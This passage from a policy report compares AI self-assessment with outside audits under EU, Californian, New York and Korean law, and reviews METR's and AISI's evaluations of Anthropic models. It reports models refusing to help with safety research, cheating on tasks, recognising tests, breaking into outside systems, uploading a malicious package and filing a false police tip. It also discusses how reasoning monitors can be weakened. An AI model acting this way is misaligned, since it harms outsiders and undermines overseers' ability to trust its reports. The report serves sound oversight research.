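Companies with large budgets can send staff to standards meetings for years, while a small vendor or a civil-society group often cannot. If the companies that would have to meet a threshold dominate the committee that writes it, they might prefer flexible process requirements instead. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that companies have had too much influence over standards in other fields, and one person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues wanted technical experts from outside industry to take part, to prevent regulatory capture.

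It is reasonable to suspect that unequal seats on the committees caused the lack of common measures in AI, but none of this shows it. The committees also had technical reasons to avoid fixed limits. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need records of who proposed a metric or a limit in the drafts, who objected and what the committee did.

The explanation also applies only to formal standards. Companies did not need a seat on any committee to publish their BBQ results.

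### No duty to use a common measure

One interviewee from a commercial developer told the researchers that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Companies' disclosures fit this well. Developers publish capability scores because they attract customers and investors. All 13 companies in the transparency index published the uses they prohibit and their terms of use, which can help them in court. Far fewer published risk tests, which neither attracted customers and investors nor helped in court.

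This accounts for the difference between the two columns of benchmarks better than the other explanations do. Scientific difficulties, cost and slow standards also affect capability tests, yet developers settled on common benchmarks for them without a legal duty. Companies produce comparable results when the market rewards doing so. The market rewards comparable safety and fairness results much less, so a regulator or large customer would have to require them.

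IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than it has to. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that a company's own priorities matter more than pressures on the whole industry. This is consistent with the absence of a duty to disclose, which leaves each company much room to follow its own priorities. The three highest scorers, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask harder questions than consumers do, though three companies are too few to establish this.

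A duty to test would help small deployers less, because many could not carry it out. An employer that lacks staff and data needs a test written by someone else, or a vendor that is required to run one. Demand from employers could also push vendors towards a common test, but in the British study the recruitment sector reported little demand from executives or customers. New York's law placed the duty on employers, who usually have less access to the tool than the vendor does.

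## Self-assessment in place of an independent audit

Most governments that write rules for AI testing let companies test themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest count. It covers laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills on general-purpose AI from 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK, Japan and Brazil, as of 30 July 2026. It excludes the US and China because it focuses on places that must govern models built elsewhere, so the count omits China's safety standard, under which providers test themselves with their own questions.

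The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions:

- 90 provisions (66%) record self-assessment;
- 30 (22%) admit an independent third party, and some of these offer self-assessment as an alternative;
- six (4%) are in binding law.

Only four of the six binding provisions require an evaluation, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. Those two are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act.

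Most provisions that name a test do not define a passing result. Safety testing is the most common type, with 21 provisions, but the great majority of these set no threshold, benchmark or failure condition. A company could comply with such a provision by running almost any safety test and keeping the result.

The figures describe the texts and don't measure what companies do. The researchers recorded each section of a document separately, so places with long guidance documents count for more. New South Wales, a single Australian state, accounts for 13 of the 136 provisions. The small number of binding provisions may also understate the pressure on companies in some countries. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

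Where Schwab and colleagues did find independent assessment, it often came from regulators who already used it for other purposes. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, expects financial firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year, as banks already do with other suppliers.

### The EU procedure for high-risk systems

The hiring-tool company will have to assess itself under binding law once the AI Act's postponed duties apply. Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, providers of hiring tools follow a procedure called internal control, in which notified bodies have no role. The same procedure applies to the other uses on the Act's high-risk list, except biometrics. The company would take these steps:

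1. It decides whether its tool is high-risk. A provider may conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons before sale and register the system anyway. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a tool that ranks applicants is unlikely to qualify.
2. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
3. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight.
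4. It verifies that its development process and its monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.
5. It signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years in case an authority asks for it.
6. It adds the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements, and registers the tool in an EU database.

Steps 2 to 4 are the whole of *Annex VI*, the part of the Act that defines internal control. The annex requires no tests beyond those the company has already run. In step 3, the company reads its own documents about tests it designed and compares the results with thresholds it chose. A company will find mistakes this way if it is careful, but it can also finish the procedure carelessly and learn nothing new about its tool.

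A provider that draws up an EU declaration of conformity assumes responsibility for compliance under Article 47 of the EU AI Act (European Commission text), so it can't later blame an assessor. The declaration must also state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility", according to the copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Buyers who know the CE mark from toys and medical devices may assume it means that an outsider has examined an AI hiring tool. They can check by looking for a notified body's identification number, which follows the mark when such a body took part in the assessment. The mark on a hiring tool will normally have no number.

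The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Annex VI unchanged but shortened the registration form for systems that providers consider exempt. The shorter form saves companies some work, but it gives outsiders less information about providers' decisions to treat a system as exempt from the procedure.

Lawmakers chose internal control because they doubted that enough outside assessors were ready to do the work, not because they thought it was as reliable as an outside assessment. *Recital 125* of the AI Act calls for an adequate procedure involving notified bodies, but limits their role "at least in an initial phase". It cites the current experience of professional certifiers, which is in product safety, and the different nature of the risks.

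The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to hiring tools later, but it must first consider how effective internal control has been and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Judging effectiveness will be difficult, because internal control lets each provider choose its own metrics and doesn't produce results the Commission could compare.

### When a notified body has to take part

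Biometric systems include those that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by physical features or infer their emotions. For these, the procedure depends on the state of the standards. A provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body in any of these cases:

- no harmonised standard exists, and neither do common specifications, which are substitute rules that the Commission can write;
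- the provider has applied only part of the standard, or none of it;
- common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them;
- the Commission has published the standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body is needed only for the restricted part.

Late standards therefore lead to more outside scrutiny of biometric systems. Following EN 18286, the quality management standard, would not spare a provider this scrutiny, because the choice of assessment procedure depends on the unfinished standards for the system itself, such as the one on accuracy. If the duties applied today, a provider of face recognition software would need a notified body to assess it.

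The reasoning behind this rule is sound. A provider that checks itself against a detailed standard written by others has less freedom to choose an easy test, so an outside auditor matters less. Without such a standard, the auditor has to supply the judgment. But the same reasoning applies to hiring tools, whose providers use internal control whether or not anyone has agreed on how to measure accuracy.

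The notified body's procedure is in *Annex VII*, from the same European Commission site. It gives an outsider considerable powers:

| Part of the assessment | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | The provider verifies it | The notified body approves it and returns for periodic audits |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines it | The notified body examines it and grants or refuses a certificate |
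| Tests | The provider relies on its own | The notified body can demand more, and runs its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
| Data | The provider has whatever it holds | The notified body gets full access to training, validation and test data where it needs them |
| The trained model | The provider has whatever access its supplier allows | The notified body gets access only on a reasoned request, after other means have failed |
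| Later changes | The provider decides whether a change calls for a new assessment | The notified body decides |

Under Annex VII, if a system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again. Internal control has no comparable step at which someone other than the provider can stop a release. However, Annex VII does not set a pass mark either, so two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same error rate.

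Products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, follow the assessment procedure in those laws. The amendments clarify that adding high-risk AI to such a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. A manufacturer that those laws allow to self-assess may still do so if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment. Notified bodies from these other fields have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, according to the official text on EUR-Lex.

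The amendments also make the Commission's AI Office responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office passes the work to notified bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf and can lose the task if they do it badly, but the provider still pays them directly.

### California, New York and South Korea

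US states have concentrated on the developers of the most powerful models. California's law, SB 53, applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses its own models. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the framework to cover how the developer defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it acts on the results and how it uses third parties. When the developer releases a model, it also publishes a report that includes summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (DLA Piper, 2025).

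None of this requires the developer to use an outside evaluator or a particular test. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess these risks. An earlier version would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give what the Assembly called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

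Developers can remove passages from what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it, and keep the full text for five years. Developers also regularly send the state what Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* calls "rolling" summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

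New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles California's law. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the third-party audit requirement and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, but kept a duty to report incidents within 72 hours.

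The main difference is supervision. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* adds that the office will enforce parts of the Act alongside the Attorney General. The office could therefore regularly examine companies' assessments if it gets the staff.

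South Korea's Framework Act covers a wider range of companies. Its duties to assess and manage risks apply to "AI business operators", which include both model developers and companies that build products on other firms' models. Schwab and colleagues found that the Act names no catastrophic risks and instead refers to areas such as public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. Under Article 30, companies offering high-impact AI need only make an effort to obtain outside verification beforehand, which is a much weaker duty than having to pass it.

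| Law | What companies assess | What others get to see | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risks, against thresholds that the developer defines | Published framework and model reports, with possible redactions; summaries sent to the state | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used one |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Catastrophic risks, as in California | Published framework and model reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Optional; lawmakers dropped an audit |
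| Framework Act (South Korea) | A broad range of risks | Some results, which go to a named authority | Companies must make an effort to obtain verification for high-impact AI |

Lawmakers in both US states considered requiring an audit but dropped the requirement, and the EU postponed its own for most high-risk uses. The lack of ready auditors was part of the reason in the EU and for the earlier California bill. These laws are therefore good evidence that self-assessment is politically acceptable and easier to introduce than an audit, but they are weak evidence that it works as well.

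### What insiders do better

Companies have advantages in assessing their own products because they can see training data, discarded test runs and customer complaints. An outsider sees only what the company hands over or what a law forces it to disclose. Even a notified body gets access to a trained model only as a last resort.

Privacy law can widen this gap. The amended AI Act lets providers use sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias when other data isn't sufficient. One condition is that no other party gets access to the data. A company relying on this rule could run a bias test that an outside auditor could not repeat on the same records.

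Insiders are also faster. The hiring-tool company can rerun its tests on the day its supplier changes the language model. Under Annex VII, a provider must tell the notified body about every change that could affect compliance and wait for a decision. If the supplier changed the model every month and each decision took three weeks, the provider would spend 36 weeks of the year waiting. The provider might put off useful corrections to avoid the delay.

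Repeated tests also cost less when the company runs them itself. Once it has written 500 pairs of résumés, another run costs little more than the computing time. An outside assessor has to learn how the product works and agree on access, and charges for both. A start-up that pays for one audit a year might have to give up many smaller tests that could have caught more faults.

Finally, insiders know where a product is likely to fail. The engineers who wrote the hiring tool's instructions may remember that it once confused two professional qualifications, and can write a test for that. This advantage is smaller for companies that buy their model. The amendments require a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and allow fines for breaches. This should help the hiring-tool company, although a small customer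 has little influence over what a large supplier offers.

All four advantages make a company better able to find faults, but they don't make it more willing to report them. The engineer who remembers the confused qualifications works for a firm that loses sales if the fault becomes known. Self-assessment can therefore replace an audit only if four conditions hold:

- somebody fixes the measure before the test;
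- others can repeat the test;
- authorities find and punish false declarations;
- the company can correct errors before they cause serious harm.

### A measure fixed beforehand

The laws only partly meet this condition. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU must define their metrics and thresholds before testing. In California, a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, according to an analysis for the state Legislature. But in both places the company still chooses the limit.

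The California rule may encourage developers to set vague limits. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that helps novices with more than 5% of the steps in making a dangerous weapon, and another promises to "take appropriate measures" if it finds a serious risk. If both models help with 8% of the steps, the first developer breaks the law by releasing its model, while the second can argue that it has complied. A common limit would remove the advantage of the vaguer promise.

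For a narrow product, meeting this condition mostly requires agreeing on how to measure. New York City already prescribes how to calculate selection ratios for hiring tools, and a regulator could also specify which applications to include. The condition is harder to meet for catastrophic risks, because nobody has a large set of past cases to check whether a threshold is set correctly.

### A test that others can repeat

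Companies are less likely to exaggerate their results if outsiders can repeat the tests, because a customer or competitor could get 80% accuracy where the company reported 95%. In practice, outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, because nearly all the developers in the 2025 transparency index published too little about their risk tests. SB 53 will not necessarily change this, since it requires summaries of the results but not the prompts, settings or answers.

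Authorities can get more information than the public can. In the EU they can ask a provider for its technical documentation, and in California the unredacted text is kept for five years. These records make a later investigation possible, but only if someone has a reason to start one.

Repeating a test may also repeat its errors. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US that passed the official laboratory test because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions during it. Another laboratory running the same test would have got the same result. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by testing the cars on ordinary roads, where one of them emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014).

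Language models can also recognise tests, even if no one designed the models to cheat. Outsiders therefore need enough access to vary the test conditions as well as repeat the original test. A customer of the hiring tool, for example, could mix a few test résumés with real applications, and the model would have difficulty telling them apart.

### False declarations that authorities find and punish

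The most relevant evidence on enforcement comes from pollution control. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined which US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept a promise to police themselves between 1993 and 2003.

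Facilities were more likely to follow through on their promise to regulate themselves when regulators closely monitored both them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

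*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), a later study by the same researchers, is more favourable to self-reporting. It found that companies that disclosed their own violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had shifted inspections away from these companies, and the results suggest that the shift was justified.

Both studies are observational. Companies chose whether to make the commitment, so those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. Air pollution regulators also have inspectors, agreed units and decades of experience, and AI regulators have little of this. The findings still suggest that AI regulators should inspect some companies that assess themselves, including ones that have reported no problems, and should not offer self-assessment to companies with a bad record.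 The EU, by contrast, lets every provider of a hiring tool use internal control, whatever its history.

The size of the fine matters as well. If a false declaration is worth g to a company, the chance of detection is p and the fine is F, the fine alone deters the company only when:

p × F > g

The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for providers that break their main duties, and the lower of the two applies to small firms. A small hiring-tool company with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most €30,000, which may be less than the cost of writing good tests for many kinds of job. Possible lawsuits and lost customers add to the deterrent, but they also depend on somebody discovering the violation.

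Even if violations were certain to be detected, the penalties might not deter the largest developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold earns $1 million in less than a day, and delaying a release by a week could cost it far more.

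Detection is the weaker of the two factors. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of risk assessment provisions require a company to share the result with a named authority. Outside the EU, none of the government bodies they identified for evaluating AI has the power to act on its findings. California protects employees who report certain dangers, which gives the state a source of information inside the companies. New York's law omits such protections, which is a loss because false claims about internal tests are very hard to detect from outside.

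### The Boeing 737 MAX

Self-assessment can fail even under a much stricter system, such as the one used in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates parts of aircraft certification to employees of the manufacturer, who act on the agency's behalf, and it did this for Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft had a new system, MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

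The US House transportation committee investigated the certification in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the outcome catastrophic. The committee concluded that Boeing withheld this from the FAA. It also described several cases in which Boeing employees who represented the FAA failed to pass on important safety information.

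Boeing worked under constraints that AI companies do not face. It had to meet detailed safety requirements that others had set in advance, and the employees who checked its work had a formal duty to the regulator. The FAA could also refuse to certify the aircraft. These safeguards did not make up for the fact that the people with the most relevant knowledge worked for a company trying to meet a schedule.

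Still, the FAA had used delegation for decades while flying became extremely safe, and the committee blamed the FAA's oversight as well as Boeing, so the case doesn't show that insiders always hide bad results. But insiders' better access to information is of little use to a regulator if the company keeps that information to itself, as Boeing did. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, but by then the punishment could only deter others.

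### Errors that the company can correct in time

The interval between the two crashes illustrates the last condition. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct the fault. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first, before the software was ready.

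Self-assessment is easier to defend for many AI products than for aircraft, because a provider that hosts its own model can withdraw it within hours. But the provider must first notice the error, and the incidents of 2026 give reason to doubt that it will.

That year, several organisations found that AI agents had acted against real systems or people during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of such incidents in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems. The testers had told the models that the environment was a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

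In October, Anthropic reported further cases of Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The site had marked the tip as spam, so it appears to have done little harm.

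These disclosures partly support self-assessment. Anthropic had the records needed to reconstruct what happened, and it published findings that were bad for its reputation. It judged the behaviour in the four break-ins to be misaligned, meaning the models had not acted as their developer intended. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Toffel and Short associated this kind of self-reporting with later improvement.

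They also show the limits of self-assessment. The tests affected outsiders, so the usual assumption that a company can safely find dangerous behaviour before release did not hold. Anthropic itself judged the impact of the October cases to be minimal. Nobody outside the company can tell how many incidents it missed, and the delay in the Philadelphia case suggests that its monitoring had gaps.

An independent tester would not necessarily have prevented the incidents, since the UK institute recorded 19 such events across ten of its own evaluation runs. Rules requiring quick reporting would have helped only a little. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer learns of an incident, so it does not shorten the time the developer takes to notice one. The law also applies to serious safety incidents, and a tip that ends up in a spam folder would probably not count as one.

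A similar delay could do more harm in hiring. If a tool screens 2,000 applicants a day and wrongly rejects 1% of them, that is 20 people a day, or 1,200 in 60 days. Correcting the tool does not help them if the jobs have gone to others. Rejected applicants usually don't know why, so few will complain, and a fault that affects one group may show up only when somebody compares selection rates between groups.

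For hiring tools, internal control is therefore easier to defend as a temporary arrangement than a permanent one. The EU could extend its biometric rule to them, requiring assessment by a notified body until a harmonised standard exists and then letting providers choose between that and internal control. The obstacle is a lack of qualified assessors, which is also the reason lawmakers gave for allowing internal control. Until there are more assessors, the Commission could start with tools that reject applicants without a recruiter's review, because undetected errors do the most damage there.

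## Outside checks added to a company's own assessment

Qualified assessors are scarce, but a company can still ask an outsider to check part of its own assessment. These checks range from reading a report to inspecting the whole organisation, and broader checks require the company to give more access.

| What the outsider does | What the company has to provide | What the outsider can find |
|---|---|---|
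| Reads the company's report | The report, preferably without redactions | Weak arguments and claims without evidence |
| Checks the records | Internal documents, raw results and answers from staff | Statements that the records contradict |
| Repeats the tests | The test items, the settings and the same version of the model | Selective or mistaken results |
| Runs new tests | Access to the model or product, and time | Problems the company did not look for |
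| Audits the organisation | Lasting access to systems, staff and decisions | Ignored rules and undisclosed models |

### Reading the report and checking the records

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the earliest, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations under the company's own safety policy. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as planting a weakness in code, that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk from the models then in use was very low but not fully negligible.

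METR spent about ten weeks on its review and checked records as well as the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided:

- the report without redactions;
- a draft review by an internal team;
- samples of data from its tests;
- answers to an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR wanted to confirm, such as that no training had quietly reduced an ability relevant to the risk.

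METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare their accounts with the company's. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this text for signs of bad intent. The text is less reliable evidence if training has pressured the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. METR's list of significant issues shrank from six to three between drafts.

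METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model than into earlier ones. The argument that the model was not dramatically more capable depended partly on those estimates.

A second review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and took about three weeks in February and March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, but raises two major objections to the evidence: the model may have recognised Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on what the model could do alone was a small survey of its own employees. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

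METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed a section of another Anthropic report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk anyway. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

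METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion all three times, but it also pointed out which parts of the argument were weak. Its reviews could not have stopped a release because the models were already in use. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a reviewer would not have had before release.

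Anthropic can also publish a risk report without an outside review. The commentator thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, had the power to request a review for the August 2026 report but had not done so.

### Repeating the company's tests

A reviewer who only reads a table of results cannot tell whether the company strayed from the test it described or left out bad runs. Repeating a sample of the tests can reveal either problem. The reviewer must also confirm that the tested model is the one customers get, since a company could supply a more cautious version.

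A company's result and an outside evaluator's will rarely match exactly. Suppose the company reports 95% accuracy on 500 questions, and the evaluator gets 92% on 500 new questions of the same kind. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the three-point gap could just barely be due to chance. The two sides should agree beforehand how large a gap needs an explanation.

Few published examples of repeated checks involve developers of leading models. Under New York's hiring law, however, state auditors rechecked companies the city had reviewed and found many more potential violations than the city had.

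### Running new tests

New tests can find problems that the company never looked for. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface, with some of Anthropic's external safeguards relaxed. It found that:

- the Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them;
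- they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models;
- on difficult factual questions they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic also saw some "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse.

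The results on factual questions show why it matters who chooses the metric. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions, answers 15 correctly and gets 15 wrong, while another refuses 10, answers 40 correctly and gets 50 wrong. The second model gives more correct answers but also more false ones, so which model a developer prefers depends on which it counts. A test by a competitor makes it harder for a developer to publish only the figure that favors its own model.

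Each company had a commercial interest in the other's results, so the exchange was not an independent audit. It was also not a fair ranking of the models. OpenAI cautioned that it had tested some models with attacks people had developed against others. A model may resist an attack designed for a competitor and still have weaknesses of its own. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for errors by its automated grader.

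Government institutes have no product to sell, and some have tested models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined three Anthropic models in 2025, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a related paper by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes a test of whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company.

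They found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research at all. The refusals matter because a developer needs models that will assist with safety work, and a test that counted only sabotage would have missed them. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.6 had improved significantly in this respect.

The test did not show that the models would never sabotage research. AISI says that testing for misbehaviour is much harder than testing for ability, because the tester has to work out what a model will do when it has the opportunity. A developer can also change a model between the pre-release test and the launch.

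### Four levels of assurance

None of these arrangements covers a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes whole-company audits for the developers of the most capable models and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how much confidence readers can have in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the model is, so an audit at a high level could conclude that a model is dangerous.

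| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, its written reasoning, the ability to switch filters off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
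| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Careless work; cherry-picked results; rules that staff did not follow | Problems outside the samples; secret systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data, and authority to examine any process or interview any relevant employee | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
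| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An auditor should word its conclusion to reflect the assurance level. At AAL-1, it might report finding no evidence in three weeks that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it could add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Only the AAL-2 conclusion would give a buyer much evidence about whether the company's published results are honest.

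Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's first sabotage review among the earliest AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, given enough investment. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI, including METR, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But the group acknowledges that the lowest level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

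Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels, though they call these figures very uncertain. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay this, but the hiring-tool company could not. The proposal also doesn't cover companies like it, which build on another firm's model without significantly extending its abilities. The hiring-tool company would still benefit from an audit of its supplier, since Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

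### External evaluators under the EU code

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further than the US state laws, which leave outside testing optional. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models can choose to sign its safety and security chapter. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. Systemic risks include help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

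An evaluator must have expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill in testing models and suitable security. The provider must give the evaluator adequate access, information and time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most tests. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluator's questions and the model's answers without permission. This prevents the provider from training its next model on the evaluator's test.

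There are two exceptions. A provider does not need external evaluators if:

- the new model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full assessment for the same risk;
- it could not find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example with a public call that stayed open for 20 business days.

Both exceptions are understandable. Repeating every test for a minor update would waste the time of scarce evaluators, and a provider cannot hire evaluators when none are available. But the provider makes the initial judgment that its new model is similarly safe, and an outsider should check that kind of judgment. A provider could also use the exception for a failed search to avoid outside evaluation, by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse.

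The code limits this to some extent. A provider that uses the second exception must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify the lack of external evaluators in its report to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can therefore question a doubtful justification, although the public may never see it.

### Short and uncertain access

Twenty business days is a short time to examine a model that its developer has tested for months. A hurried evaluator may underestimate what the model can do. Research listed on the AISI website found that raising the usual limits on computing changes the measured capability of AI agents. If a model completes a difficult cyberattack only after many expensive attempts, an outside evaluator with a small budget may wrongly report that the model cannot carry it out.

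Access also depends heavily on developers' goodwill. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the British institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. The break does not seem to have been complete, since by December the institute had tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, as it describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. But the developers could decide whether such testing happened, so the institute could not plan its work around it.

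Evaluators can cause harm themselves, so developers have a legitimate reason to be careful. After AI agents acted against real people in one of its cyber tests, AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its work around the start of October. Other evaluators should have to meet similar security requirements, particularly if they get deeper access than AISI had.

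### Control over publication

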